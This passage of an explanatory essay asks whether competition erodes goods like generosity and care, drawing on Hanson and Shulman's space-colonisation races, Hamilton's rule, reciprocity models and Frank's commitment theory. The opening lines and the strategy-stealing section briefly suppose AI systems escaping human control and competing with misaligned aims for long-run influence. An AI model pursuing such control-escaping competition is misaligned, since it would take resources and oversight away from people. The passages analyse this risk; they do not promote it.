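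They also doubt that blind selection would return if AI escaped human control. They suggest that AI systems far more intelligent than people would plan their own evolution. This is persuasive for a single system without rivals. But several competing systems would each have to plan with the others in mind, and Harris's result under locking holds however cleverly programs choose their successors.

### Time and compensation

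Modern life shows little sign that competition is gradually removing everything people value. Incomes are far above subsistence, and Assadi notes that many practices that seem disadvantageous are widespread. For example, many countries restrict nuclear energy more heavily than fossil fuels, even though nuclear energy is generally safer.

Selection may not have had time to remove goods that carry a fitness cost. Small costs take many human generations to show, and by then new technology may have changed which practices are best. Assadi expects selection to have more effect if technological change ever slows, because the same practices would then stay advantageous for much longer.

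Present wealth may not last either. Malthus argued that if population grows exponentially while resources grow only linearly, people soon reach the limits of what the land can provide. The blog post *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025) calls this logic inescapable, given the premises and enough time. For the past two centuries, economies have grown faster than populations. Bostrom attributes this to the slowness of human reproduction and to most people wanting fewer children than they could have. Neither limit would apply to minds that could copy themselves at will. Their numbers might double within days, and even expansion into space at the speed of light would not keep up, because the resources within reach would grow only as a power of time.

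Boudry and Friederich interpret the same two centuries differently. Falling birth and death rates have already weakened natural selection among people, and Boudry and Friederich expect greater intelligence to weaken it further. But minds that copy themselves would avoid the Malthusian condition only if something limited their copying. If even one lineage ignored that limit, it could bring the condition back despite the restraint of all the others.

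Other people's generosity might still compensate the carriers. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* argues that Alexander is too pessimistic, and that niceness can win if people are only 95% selfish rather than 100%. Suppose that a good costs its carriers a tenth of their income, that a third of the population carries it, and that everyone else gives them 5% of their own income. With two donors for every carrier, the gifts cover the whole cost. But anyone who gives nothing grows faster than the donors, so the willingness to give is also a costly good, unless it brings the donors some advantage. Bostrom and Alexander both conclude that lasting protection would need a power able to set the terms of competition for everyone.

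## Compete first, pursue the good later

Another reply to the argument is that, although competition is open and pursuing good things is a disadvantage, no one has to pursue them while the competition lasts. A patient agent could behave exactly like its rivals until it has secured its share of the world, and only then use that share for what it values.

The generous community from the opening example could reinvest its tenth for a century, as its neighbours do, and only then start giving. It would still hold half of the joint wealth, and its yearly gift would be about 2.6 times as large as if it had given all along. But the strangers who needed help during that century would get nothing from it.

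### The strategy-stealing assumption

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano stated the idea in general form while considering AI systems whose aims conflict with people's. The assumption is that whatever strategy such an AI could use to shape the long-run future, an equally large group of people has a matching strategy that would win them about as much *flexible influence*. Flexible influence, such as money or computing power, is useful for many different goals. The assumption's name comes from game theory, where some proofs show that the second player has no winning strategy because the first player could copy it.

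Suppose people control 99% of all resources and an AI with other aims controls 1%. People could split into 99 coalitions with 1% each, and every coalition could do whatever the AI does. All hundred players would then be equally strong and use the same strategy, so each could expect 1% of the eventual influence, and people together could expect 99%. They might do even better by cooperating to shut the AI down.

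This symmetry protects people's share but not the total. If the best strategy is to threaten destruction or to waste resources in a race, people may end up with 99% of very little.

The symmetry may also fail. Christiano worried that easily checked aims are easier to build into both institutions and AI systems. Groups may find it easier to coordinate around simple aims. People have to stay alive and sane while they compete, but some of their rivals need not care about either. A small group can leave common tasks, such as preventing extinction, to larger groups and still benefit.

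People also want to enjoy some of their resources now. Christiano thought this might give AI systems a one-time advantage without changing how the competition goes afterwards. In the comments on Christiano's post, the computer engineer Wei Dai objected that even a one-time advantage could deprive people of much of the universe's potential value. If two sides start out equal and one consumes half of its resources before competing, its share falls from a half to a third. It can keep that third by copying its rival from then on, but copying won't recover what it consumed.

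### Burning the cosmic commons

Space settlement would test patience severely, because the race could last billions of years with no authority to enforce rules. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) pictured space as a desert with scattered oases, such as stars. A seed lands at an empty oasis, grows into a colony and launches more seeds, most of which fail on the way. The first seed to arrive gets the oasis, since it is hard to see how anyone could enforce property rights against ships travelling near the speed of light. Colonists differ in their values, and each colony acts for itself.

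Let N be the number of seeds a colony launches, and let A be the number it would have to launch for one to survive the trip on average. At the frontier, where every oasis ahead is still empty, the average number of new colonies it founds is

G = N / A

Suppose one colony waits until it can launch 1,000 seeds, and one seed in 500 survives. It founds two new colonies. Another colony launches 500 seeds as soon as it can and founds only one new colony, but does so earlier. The second line maintains its numbers and moves ahead of the first. After many generations, only the fastest lines remain at the frontier, and for them G equals one. Their growth at each oasis only makes up for their losses in the flights between oases.

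Frontier colonists would therefore use a lot of resources to send seeds slightly farther. If only one ordinary seed in a trillion survives a trip, making the seeds twice as hardy raises that to one in a million, so in Hanson's model a colony would put up to a million times as many resources into each hardier seed. Colonists who fell behind would chase the frontier instead of building anything lasting. Hanson compares the wave to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks.

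The model assumes technology has stopped improving. It also mostly leaves out slower waves of colonists with different preferences, who might use what the first wave left behind. Hanson considers this perhaps its most serious omission.

*The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson, 2008) later described a less desolate outcome. Colonists could occasionally divert a tiny fraction of their resources to settling down far behind the frontier and still keep up at the frontier for a long time. Competition selects against this "only weakly", and settlers at a few oases could soon repopulate a whole region. Hanson assumes that defending a developed oasis takes far fewer resources than conquering it, so the first settlers could keep what they held. Their values would depend on the settling habits their ancestors happened to carry.

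### Shulman's calculation

The researcher Carl Shulman replied to Hanson in a September 2012 blog post, which the *Timeline of Carl Shulman publications* lists as "Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading". Shulman imagined a civilisation of more deliberate settlers who want to fill the universe with rich, happy lives, and a neighbouring civilisation of locusts. The settlers could expand at nearly full speed until they reached the most distant galaxies they could, and only then turn their resources into happy lives.

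Its probes would have to carry that plan. Shulman supposed that a probe needs perhaps many exabytes (billions of gigabytes) of data for navigation and manufacturing. Instructions to produce welfare later might add one part in a billion to that data. Since engines, fuel and shielding could weigh far more than the memory, the instructions might slow the probe by only one part in a trillion. By the time the locusts had travelled 10 billion light-years, the other probes would be a hundredth of a light-year behind, a distance light covers in less than four days. Meteorite impacts and the uneven spacing of stars would make far more difference.

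In an infinite universe, even this penalty would eventually shrink the slower civilisation's share of space towards zero. Suppose the two civilisations start 10 light-years apart, and probes can fly freely past settled stars. If one civilisation is slower by a fraction p, its rival eventually surrounds it, and the region the slower one reaches first is only about 10/p light-years across.

| Speed penalty | Width of the region the slower civilisation reaches first |
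|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 light-years |
| One in a million | 10 million light-years |
| One in a billion | 10 billion light-years |
| One in a trillion | 10 trillion light-years |

Because the universe is expanding, no one can ever reach galaxies more than about 15 billion light-years away. With a penalty of one in a trillion, both sides run out of reachable galaxies long before the locusts can surround anyone, and they divide the reachable universe almost equally. Shulman's figures are guesses, but a penalty a hundred times larger would hardly change the result. A 1% penalty, however, would confine the slower civilisation to a small part of one galaxy.

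Shulman expected the patient civilisation to begin by burning whole star systems for speed, as long as this gained more resources than it used. As empty galaxies ran out, extra speed would gain less, and the civilisation would have no reason to burn the last galaxies it reached.

There are also physical reasons to expect less burning than in Hanson's model. Anders Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, points out that probes able to jump between galaxies would need few generations to cross the universe, which gives selection little time to work. Extra fuel also buys less and less speed. If a civilisation puts a fraction f of its resources into the probes themselves and converts the rest perfectly into energy to accelerate them, they reach

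speed = √(1 − f²) × the speed of light

Using 90% of the resources as fuel gives 99.5% of light speed, and using 99% gives 99.995%. Dust and radiation may limit probes to a lower speed. Once both sides reach that speed, burning more resources could only add probes, launched on the chance that some rival probes fail.

In a comment on the post, Hanson accepted much of Shulman's argument. A civilisation that controlled a large part of the early frontier could end up with a large part of the unburned resources if it first competed as aggressively as everyone else. But he noted that this would take a great deal of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

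### Strategies that good agents cannot copy

A patient civilisation can copy rivals who want to use their resources eventually, because they also have a reason to save, but locusts have no such reason. Suppose that burning a star would speed up the next wave of probes just enough to capture half a star's worth of extra territory. A patient civilisation would end up with fewer resources if it did this, but a locust would do it anyway. The patient civilisation must then either waste resources as the locust does or lose territory. Two patient civilisations could agree to leave such stars alone.

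The size of the locusts' advantage depends on physics. If probes soon reach a speed limit, burning more stars gains little. The advantage would be much larger if locusts could also seize settled territory. Sandberg assumes they could not, because the owners could destroy their resources rather than surrender them, leaving an invader with a loss. He adds that this deters only invaders who want the resources. A patient civilisation facing an enemy that simply wanted its neighbours gone might have to keep using the resources it had gained for weapons.

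Shulman doubted that many people would support the huge effort of launching probes that did nothing but expand. Locusts could also arise without anyone designing them, if agents that pursue growth as a means to something else come to want it for its own sake. People who plan to get rich and then give their money away face the same danger, and some donate while young because they fear losing the wish to give. If 1% of the lineages that still have their original aim lose it each generation, and none recovers it, only 37% will still have it after 100 generations, even if losing it gives no growth advantage.

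Even if copying is error-free, somebody has to check that each new design shares its makers' values. A lineage indifferent to its successors' values can skip these checks and try new designs more freely. If the checks slow growth in every generation, a patient agent has a recurring disadvantage after all.

Moral limits on means create a different problem. Suppose the fastest way to build probes uses workers that suffer. An agent that adds up happiness and suffering might adopt the method and plan to outweigh the harm later by creating many more happy lives. If an agent thinks it wrong to make some beings suffer for the benefit of others, those later lives would not make up for the harm, so it would have to build more slowly.

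Some rivals also avoid the cost of protecting fragile beings. People need food, air and protection from diseases that would not affect machines, and an enemy could take them hostage. But protecting them need not slow growth for long. If protecting a fixed population takes 1% of a civilisation's wealth, and that wealth then doubles ten times, the same protection takes only about 0.001%. The share stays high if the population grows as fast as the wealth, or if enemies keep finding threats that are more expensive to defend against.

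### Goods that can wait and goods that cannot

Someone who wants as many happy digital lives as possible has little reason to start creating them during the race, because they can be created later. Waiting may even allow more of them, since the same energy would support far more computation in a colder universe. Sandberg cites an estimate that using resources too early could reduce their value by a factor of 10³⁰.

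Someone who is suffering now will be dead by the time the competition is over, so helping them cannot be postponed. A donor who wants only to reduce total suffering might prefer to save the money and help other people later. But for a donor who cares about this particular person, helping somebody else in a billion years is no substitute.

A craft or ritual that people learn only by taking part in it dies with its last practitioners, so a society that wants to spread it later must keep some people practising it in the meantime. That may take very few. A thousand practitioners in a population of ten billion are one person in ten million, and a society could support that many while it competed. This would not satisfy people who value the tradition as a way of life for everyone, since almost everyone would live without it for generations.

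The timing of a cost can matter much more than its size. The table shows how the odds of a good's carriers against a rival have changed since the start.

| Cost to the carriers | Odds left after 100 generations | Odds left after 1,000 generations |
|---|---|---|
| One part in a trillion, once | 99.9999999999% | 99.9999999999% |
| Half of all resources, once | 50% | 50% |
| 1% in every generation | 37% | 0.004% |

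Shulman's penalty is like the one in the top row. It slows the probes on every trip, but the total delay never exceeds about a week because the universe is finite. If each generation has its own sufferers and helping them slows growth by 1%, care that has to begin now belongs in the bottom row.

Patience also requires that the competition end, or ease enough for the winners to use what they have gained. Cosmic expansion would eventually end a race for new galaxies, but competition among firms and states has no comparable end date. A state that postpones generosity until it has no dangerous rivals may never begin, and in the meantime its citizens will live much as they would under a government that never valued generosity.

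## Care for beings who cannot reciprocate

People who are suffering now cannot wait for the competition to end, so helping them lowers the helpers' fitness in every generation. People still help them, though one might expect selection to have removed the wish to do so long ago. *Why humans might help strangers* gives the examples of passengers who give up their seats to elderly strangers, passers-by who help parents carry prams down the stairs, and donors who send money to people they never expect to meet. Other people spend years looking after injured animals or adults with severe disabilities. The several explanations of why such care exists differ on how long it will last.

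### Hamilton's rule

A gene that makes its bearer help relatives can spread even if the helper loses by it, because the relatives may carry the same gene. The biologist W. D. Hamilton showed in 1964 that selection favours such help when

r × b > c

Here c is the expected number of offspring the helper loses by helping, and b is the expected number the recipient gains. Relatedness, r, measures how much more likely the two are to share a gene than random members of the population. It is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins.

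Suppose a woman shares her food with her sister during a famine, and as a result she raises one child fewer and her sister raises three more. Sisters have a relatedness of 1/2, so the three extra children count as 1.5, which is more than one, and selection favours sharing. Cousins have a relatedness of only 1/8, so the same gift to a cousin would count as 3/8 of a child, and the cousin would have to raise more than eight extra children for selection to favour sharing. An unrelated stranger has a relatedness of zero, so no benefit is large enough. Any two people share more than 99% of their genes, but this doesn't change the result, because selection acts only on the variants in which people differ.

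A stranger who returns the favour may still be worth helping. One who can return nothing is not, by this rule.

Hamilton's rule, taken strictly, also fails to explain some care for relatives. Its benefit term, b, counts offspring, so it is close to zero for a sister who is too ill ever to have children or to help raise anyone else's. Yet some families nurse such a sister for decades.

### Care that misfires

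Animals cannot detect each other's genes, so they recognise relatives by cues, such as which chicks are in the nest. People do something similar. Israeli children raised together in communal nurseries rarely married each other, as if they had come to regard one another as siblings. An animal or person that relies on such cues will sometimes care for an unrelated infant or a puppy as if it were kin.

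The philosophers Buchanan and Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, think early humans probably lived in large, competing groups from the start, as chimpanzees do, in which case they were probably always selective about whom they helped. Buchanan and Powell also consider the possibility that people first lived in tiny family groups and rarely met anyone else. Those people may not have needed to be selective. If nine out of ten people they met were siblings and the rest were unrelated, average relatedness was 0.45, and selection would have favoured helping everyone whenever the benefit to the recipient was more than 2.2 times the fitness cost to the helper. When groups grew and only one encounter in ten was with a sibling, the benefit had to be more than 20 times the cost, so selection would then have favoured people who helped more selectively.

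Birds can mistakenly care for another species' chick for weeks, even after it has destroyed their whole brood. The common cuckoo lays its egg in the nest of a smaller bird, such as a reed warbler. When the cuckoo chick hatches, it pushes the other eggs out. The warblers keep feeding it even when it has grown much larger than they are.

Warblers may keep feeding cuckoo chicks partly because a more suspicious bird would raise fewer young of its own. Suppose that cuckoos take over three nests in every hundred, and that a warbler could learn to reject every cuckoo chick but would also reject 4% of its own broods by mistake. In a hundred nests, it would reject three cuckoos and lose about four broods of its own. If cuckoos took over ten nests in a hundred, rejecting them could leave the warbler with more surviving young, provided the season left time for another brood. Some hosts have evolved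 to reject cuckoo chicks. Australia's superb fairy-wren, for example, often abandons a nest that contains only a cuckoo chick.

If human care for strangers is a mistake of this kind, it will last only while correcting it would do more harm than good to fitness. Better ways of telling relatives from strangers would reduce that harm.

### Helping when in doubt

Some generosity may be a reasonable bet, because people who expect never to meet again sometimes do. *Are Humans Too Generous and Too Punitive* gives the example of a traveller who tips a waiter in a country she never plans to visit again. The waiter is not a relative, he cannot repay her, and nobody she knows is watching, but her plans could change.

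Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011), in *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity*, simulated selection under this uncertainty. In each generation, 500 agents met in pairs. Some pairs met once and others repeatedly, and each agent saw an imperfect clue about which kind of meeting it was in. An agent could either refuse to help, or help in the first round and then copy what its partner had done in the previous round. Agents reproduced in proportion to their winnings, and each simulation ran for 10,000 generations.

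In the first set of simulations, agents drew the best possible conclusion from the clue. At first they almost never helped when they judged a meeting to be a one-off, but this tendency could evolve. In the examples below, half of all pairs met only once, and help gave the partner three times as much as the helper gave up.

| Chance that a supposed one-off would in fact continue | Average length of repeated meetings | How often agents evolved to help in supposed one-offs |
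|---|---|---|
| 16% | 5 rounds | 87% |
| 16% | 10 rounds | 96% |
| 7% | 10 rounds | 47% |

In the second set, agents always acted on their beliefs, but evolution could change how much evidence they needed before believing they would meet a partner again. They became very reluctant to conclude that they would never meet a partner again. With the same payoffs, they helped in about 60% of one-off meetings and refused to help in only 1% of repeated ones.

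The two possible mistakes have very different costs. Helping somebody who never returns wastes one gift, while snubbing a future partner loses a whole series of exchanges. If the partner is willing to return help, p is the chance that the meeting will continue, and n is the average number of rounds when it does, then helping pays if

p × (n − 1) × (b − c) > c

With ten rounds, and help that uses one unit and provides three, p has to be above about 5.6%. The 7% in the last row of the table is barely above this threshold, which helps explain why agents in that row helped less often.

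This explains tipping well but nursing poorly. The agents stop helping a partner who gives nothing back, and Delton and colleagues note that unconditional helping cannot evolve in such a setting even if every meeting is repeated. When a patient will never recover, it is also about as clear as it could be that the help will not be returned. The explanation covers only the first kindness to a stranger who might or might not return it.

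It is disputed whether reciprocity explains even ordinary cooperation. *Super-additive cooperation* (Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues, 2024) finds that ambiguous reciprocity, a class of strategies that most models ignore, undermines cooperation even when the same individuals meet repeatedly. If so, repeated meetings in the past may not explain why people are generous in one-off meetings today.

### Care as a signal

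Kindness to the helpless may also impress other people. Someone who looks after a dying stranger can hardly expect a favour in return, so her care is better evidence of her character than a gift to a rich neighbour would be.

A signal of this kind is honest only if it is worth sending for trustworthy people but not for cheats. *Cooperating to show that you care* compares it to the begging of chicks, which can be honest because food is worth more to a hungry chick than to a full one. Suppose that a year of volunteering in a hospice reduces a volunteer's payoff by five units but attracts a business partner. An honest volunteer will keep the partner for years and gain eight units from the partnership, while a cheat will lose the partner after the first fraud and gain only three. Only the honest person has a reason to volunteer, so the partner can safely choose the volunteer.

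In *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) tested the related idea that when people help without first checking how much they must sacrifice, others may conclude that they will not desert a partner when helping demands more. In one experiment, participants could choose whether to find out the exact cost of cooperating before they decided. In the other, the experimenters measured how long participants took to decide. In both, participants were more likely to cooperate without calculating when others could observe how they decided. Others saw those who did so as more trustworthy, and they did in fact prove more trustworthy.

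The link between uncalculating help and being watched is now much less secure than it looked in 2016. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) repeated 26 online experiments, including one result from this paper. That result did not replicate with 1,826 participants, compared with 735 in the original. They did not test the paper's other results.

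Signalling has another weakness as an explanation of care. In the model of *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules*, people contribute to a shared project because this shows that they are patient enough to repay trust later. Their decision does not depend on how much good the project does, so they would contribute even if it benefited nobody, as with some displays of loyalty. Care for people who can give nothing back can therefore survive as a signal, since the signal does not depend on their usefulness. But it has no advantage over an equally demanding display that helps no one, and it loses to any less demanding proof of the same qualities.

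### Competition between groups

Perhaps caring groups beat uncaring ones. The difficulty is that within each group, those who care less do better.

Suppose carers make up 80% of one group and 20% of another of equal size, and in both they leave 2% fewer descendants than non-carers. For the carers' overall share to rise, the first group has to grow about 2.2% faster per generation than the second. If the shares are 55% and 45%, it has to grow about 22% faster. Competition between groups can therefore support care only if the groups' shares of carers remain quite different, and migration, marriage between groups and imitation all make them more similar.

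In the experiments of *Between-group competition and human cooperation*, participants decided how much to contribute to a common fund that benefited their whole group. They contributed much more when their group competed with others, even though the experimenters formed new groups every round. Competition also raised average earnings, whereas punishing people who contribute too little usually costs more than it gains.

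But those experiments show how people respond to rivalry now, not how the psychology behind their responses evolved. In the models of Efferson and colleagues, neither competition between groups nor repeated meetings reliably produce cooperation by themselves, but the two together can. The strategies that evolve under both conditions often cooperate with members of the same group and refuse to cooperate with outsiders. Efferson and colleagues found the same pattern in an experiment in Papua New Guinea.

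Competition between groups favours care for soldiers wounded in the group's defence, and for members who will recover or who know something useful. It does not favour helping foreigners or animals. It even favours abandoning members who will always be a burden, since a group that abandoned them would have more resources for competing with other groups.

### The archaeology of care

Some fossils suggest that people looked after the disabled long before there were hospitals or states. Shanidar 1, an older Neanderthal man found in a cave in Iraqi Kurdistan, had survived a blow that crushed his left eye socket and probably damaged his sight. He had also lost his right forearm and hand, and he walked abnormally. Trinkaus and Villotte (2017), in *External auditory exostoses and hearing loss in the Shanidar 1 Neandertal*, add that bony growths had closed off his right ear canal, leaving him hard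 of hearing on at least one side. They describe this as a serious handicap for a hunter-gatherer. Cranium 4, a much older skull from Atapuerca in Spain, also belonged to someone with hearing loss from a blocked ear canal. Trinkaus and Villotte take both cases as support for the view that these people lived in groups that helped them.

Sceptics object that survival does not prove care. Wild chimpanzees that lose a hand to a poacher's snare can live for years without anyone feeding them. Hearing loss makes hunting more dangerous, but people with hearing loss can still dig up roots.

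If Shanidar 1's companions did feed him, Hamilton's rule or ordinary exchange may explain why. He may have been their father or uncle, and even with one hand he could have minded children, kept a fire going and remembered where to find water in a dry year. His injuries suggest that Neanderthals tolerated weakened companions and perhaps supported them, but they cannot show that anyone supported a companion who had nothing left to offer.

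### Safety and the widening of concern

None of these explanations comes close to predicting campaigns against slavery abroad or laws against cruelty to animals. Buchanan and Powell argue that the standard evolutionary account, which treats morality as a tool for cooperating within groups, cannot explain concern this broad, and they begin their own account with the water flea.

Some water fleas grow spines and helmets only if they detect chemical traces of predators while developing. This armour protects them but takes energy and slows them down, so a flea in safe water does better without it. Buchanan and Powell suggest that hostility to outsiders works the same way. People develop it when they grow up among signs of danger from other groups, such as raids, infectious disease or competition for scarce resources. Where those signs are absent, people lose more than they gain from hostility,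 because it gets in the way of trade, marriage and alliances. A morality that includes outsiders is then a "luxury good", which becomes common and stable only in very favourable conditions. It shrinks again if the danger returns or if enough people believe it has, and people in power may gain from spreading that belief.

Several kinds of evidence fit this view. Across cultures, xenophobia is more common where there is more infectious disease. Bonobos, which have plentiful food, live fairly peacefully with neighbouring groups, while chimpanzees, whose food is scarcer and more scattered, often raid and kill their neighbours. Buchanan and Powell also cite experiments in which one person proposes how to divide a sum of money with a stranger, and both get nothing if the stranger refuses. People from societies with developed markets tend to offer fairer shares than people from societies without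 them.

The disease correlation is hard to interpret because countries with more infection also tend to be poorer and have weaker governments. The money experiments concern strangers who can refuse an offer, and markets teach people to treat strangers as possible customers, which is quite different from caring about those who will never buy or sell anything. Buchanan and Powell accept much of this. They think even friendly relations between groups probably rested on self-interest for most of history, and that safety makes deeper concern possible but does not guarantee it. They also think favouritism towards one's own group is harder to change than hostility to others.

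The theory is also hard to test because it counts imagined danger as well as real danger. If a rich and secure country turns against its minorities, Buchanan and Powell can reply that its citizens felt threatened. A fair test would have to measure the sense of threat separately from attitudes toward minorities, and before those attitudes changed.

Buchanan and Powell use the theory to argue against conservatives who think that evolution has set narrow limits on human sympathy. But if concern for outsiders lasts only in very favourable conditions, the conservatives are right about all other conditions. The theory predicts that in a Malthusian condition, where competition for resources never eases, people's concern would narrow to their own group.

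### If agents could tell who will never repay

All these explanations rely to some extent on ignorance. People today are bad at judging who can be trusted. *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers* reports that people can't tell from a short conversation who will cheat, though some theorists expect emotions such as sympathy to reveal who is honest. A hard test of any explanation is to suppose that agents can tell who will never repay them, and can easily prove their own trustworthiness, for example by letting an auditor inspect them. What would then sustain care for animals, for severely disabled people, or for digital minds with no power?

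Care by mistake would disappear first, since an agent that can identify its relatives has no reason to feed a cuckoo chick. Generosity that depends on uncertainty about whether a meeting will be repeated would shrink as that uncertainty shrank. If the chance that a supposed one-off meeting will continue falls to 1%, with the payoffs used above, helping has a net benefit only if repeated meetings last more than 51 rounds on average. At zero, it never does. The openness that Buchanan and Powell describe would also become more selective. Groups gained from being open to strangers because strangers could be traders or allies, and an agent that could identify the traders and allies would not need to be open to anyone else.

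A better answer based on signalling is that partners may want to know more than whether a firm pays its debts, which a cheap audit can show. Anyone can lose their power, and an ally who looks after the weak will still be a friend when that happens. On this view, partners value kindness to the helpless for itself, and an audit would make it easier to see.

A competitor that promises to look after only its own former allies can give its allies the same assurance as one that cares for every helpless being. An auditor who can verify general kindness can presumably verify this narrower promise too. If there are nine other helpless beings for every former ally in need, the narrower promise provides the same security while requiring care for only a tenth as many. Competition between groups also favors narrower care, because a group can be loyal to its own members without helping anyone outside.

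The narrower promise does protect many disabled people. Nobody knows in advance who will have a serious accident, so everyone has a reason to commit to a scheme that supports victims for life, even those who can give nothing back. The same holds for disabilities present from birth if future parents join before they know anything about their children. Better tests weaken such schemes, because parents who learn that their risk is low can save money by leaving, and those who remain have to pay more. Compulsory membership would prevent this within a community, but a rival community could refuse to admit families at high risk.

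Self-interest gives people much less reason to care for animals than for the other two groups. Working dogs might count as former allies, and a farmer has a reason to keep cattle healthy until they are sold. But people join insurance schemes to protect themselves against misfortunes they could suffer, and none of them risks becoming an animal. Kindness to a wild animal brings no repayment, and under the hard test, an audit could prove whatever that kindness proves with fewer resources. Of the three groups, animals depend most on people who simply value their welfare and accept the competitive disadvantage.

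Unlike animals, powerless digital minds might later gain power. A program that can do nothing for anyone today could later run on faster hardware, gain legal rights or control money, and it might remember who treated it well. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of a returned favour would justify a small kindness if the favour were worth more than a thousand times what the helper gave up. Exact copies of a mind also have a reason to help each other. They are as closely related as two minds can be, so Hamilton's rule favours helping a copy whenever it gains more than the helper loses. But the gain has to be more copies or more resources for them, so the rule doesn't favour helping a copy that will never have either. The owners of a digital mind may also be able to ensure that it never acquires any power. They would then have no need to fear its resentment or hope for its gratitude, and self-interest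 would give them no reason to treat it well.

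## Sacred values and emotional commitment

Acting only on self-interest can be a weakness when other people know about it. They can rob somebody who never finds it worthwhile to fight back, and they have good reason to distrust somebody who keeps promises only when doing so benefits them. A person with a *sacred value*, a commitment they refuse to trade for money or other ordinary goods, may be robbed less often and trusted more. These advantages would offset at least part of the commitment's fitness cost.

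### Tying one's own hands

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, described a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000. The seller knows this, so the buyer can't credibly refuse to pay more than $16,000. But suppose the buyer makes a binding bet of $5,000 with a third person that he won't pay more than $16,000. Buying the house for $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, more than it is worth to him, so the seller has to accept $16,000 or keep the house.

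The bet works only if the seller knows about it and cannot undo it. Schelling points out that the seller could offer the third person a small sum to release the buyer, and threaten to sell for $16,000 otherwise, which would leave the third person with nothing.

Schelling also imagined a culture in which the words "cross my heart" are absolutely binding. Whoever first swears to a final offer wins the bargain. If people bargain by letter, each may sign a binding offer before the other's arrives, and then there is no sale. If only some people believe in the oath, and everyone knows who they are, the believers have the advantage because nobody else can make a binding final offer.

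Promises raise the same problem as threats. Ridley (1996), in *Virtue is a grace*, retells Schelling's story of a kidnapper who wants to free his victim but fears she will go to the police. She would gladly promise to keep silent, but once free she would have no reason to keep her word. Schelling suggested that she confess to a terrible crime of her own, so that each could expose the other, but few victims have such a crime to confess.

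### A briefcase worth $200

In *Passions within Reason* (1988), the economist Robert Frank argued that emotions can bind people when no bet or contract is available. In one of his examples, a thief wants a briefcase worth $200. If the thief takes it, the owner can get it back and send the thief to jail, but only by spending a day in court and losing $300 in earnings. Suppose the briefcase is also worth $200 to the thief, and jail is as bad for the thief as losing $1,000.

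| What happens | Owner's result | Thief's result |
|---|---|---|
| No theft | 0 | 0 |
| Theft, and the owner lets it go | −$200 | +$200 |
| Theft, and the owner goes to court | −$300 | −$1,000 |

If a stolen briefcase is worth $200 and going to court over it would cost $300, a calculating owner will let it go. A thief who foresees this will steal it. But if the thief knows that the theft would make the owner angry enough to go to court anyway, he will leave the briefcase alone, and the owner loses nothing because he never has to carry out the threat.

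Thieves have to be able to see the owner's temper. Let q be the share of thieves who recognise it and stay away, and suppose that all the others steal. For each thief who comes along, the angry owner loses $300 × (1 − q) on average, while the calculating owner loses $200. Anger pays if

q > 1/3

An owner whose temper nobody can see loses $100 more at every theft than a calculating one.

The temper must also be hard to fake. If it were easy to fake, pretenders would deter just as many thieves as people with a real temper, and would lose $200 instead of $300 whenever the pretence failed. Pretenders would therefore do better, and thieves would learn to ignore displays of anger.

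A calculating owner can get some of the same protection without anger. If other thieves are watching, deterring even one of them is worth losing an extra $100 in court. Anger gives the owner a real advantage when going to court would build no reputation, such as after a theft that nobody will hear about or one on the owner's last day in town. A calculating owner has no reason to sue in these cases, and a thief who knows this will wait for one.

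### Honest partners and mimics

Guilt and shame may make promises credible, as anger does threats. Robert Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, notes that a blush may give away a lie, but that people known to blush have a great advantage when others need to trust them. If two friends open a restaurant, with one cooking and the other keeping the accounts, each could easily cheat the other, so each would like a partner who would feel too guilty to try.

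Frank's later book gives numbers for such partnerships. Two honest partners earn four units each, and two cheats earn two each. When an honest person works with a cheat, the cheat earns six and the honest person nothing. Honest people can avoid cheats by checking a partner's character first, which uses up one unit.

If more than 75% of people are honest, checking is a waste, because an honest person who picks a partner at random earns more on average than the three units they would earn by checking. But then cheats easily find victims and earn two units more than honest people, so the share of cheats grows. Below 75%, honest people check, find each other and earn three units each, while the cheats are left with one another and earn two, so the honest share grows. The population therefore settles at about 75% honest people and 25% cheats.

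With the same payoffs, the honest share depends on how much checking takes:

| Units used up by checking | Share of honest people at which the population settles |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 90% |
| 1 | 75% |
| 1.6 | 60% |
| More than 2 | None |

In the last row, honest people earn less than cheats even after finding each other, so honesty dies out.

### Can people recognise a commitment?

In *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor*, Reed and DeScioli (2017) describe an online experiment in which participants offered a partner a share of a dollar, and the partner could accept the offer or reject it and leave both with nothing. Before making an offer, each participant read a demand from the partner and watched a short video of her face. The partner was actually an actress who looked either angry or neutral. Participants offered more on average to the angry partner when she demanded 70%, but her expression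 made no difference when she demanded half. They conclude that an angry face makes a doubtful threat more believable, whereas people already expect a partner to refuse less than half.

The experiment also raises a problem for the theory. A trained actress produced the angry face on request, so it cannot be very hard to fake.

Other work suggests that anger works poorly on people whose cooperation one needs. In an experiment reported in *Shall I Show My Emotions?*, people dividing money offered the most to partners with happy faces, less to those with neutral faces, and the least to those with angry or disgusted faces. Earlier research reviewed in *Anger Expression in Negotiation* found that anger can win concessions but leaves the other side less willing to negotiate with the same person again, which matters much more to a merchant dealing with a customer than to an owner confronting a thief.

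Evidence about promises is mixed too. Reed and DeScioli filmed people talking before a game in which each could cooperate or cheat. Those who smiled more were more likely to cooperate, whether or not their smiles looked heartfelt, but the people they smiled at were not clearly more likely to cooperate in return.

*Altruists with Green Beards* (Fehr and Fischbacher, 2005) reports the most damaging result for Frank. Biologists call any visible mark by which altruists could recognise each other a "green beard". In the experiments the paper describes, people predicted their partners' choices better than chance, but selfish players still earned more than those who cooperated with cooperators. Honest people must therefore recognise each other well enough, and avoid cheats often enough, to make up for what they lose when they are cheated.

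In his reply, *Altruists with Green Beards: Still Kicking?* (2005), Frank restated a strict standard. Economists may assume that people have tastes beyond self-interest only if those tastes plausibly do not hamper them in competing for resources. Honest players who earn less than selfish ones appear to fail this standard. But laboratory partners are usually strangers who meet for a few minutes, while people often know a business partner for years before trusting them with money.

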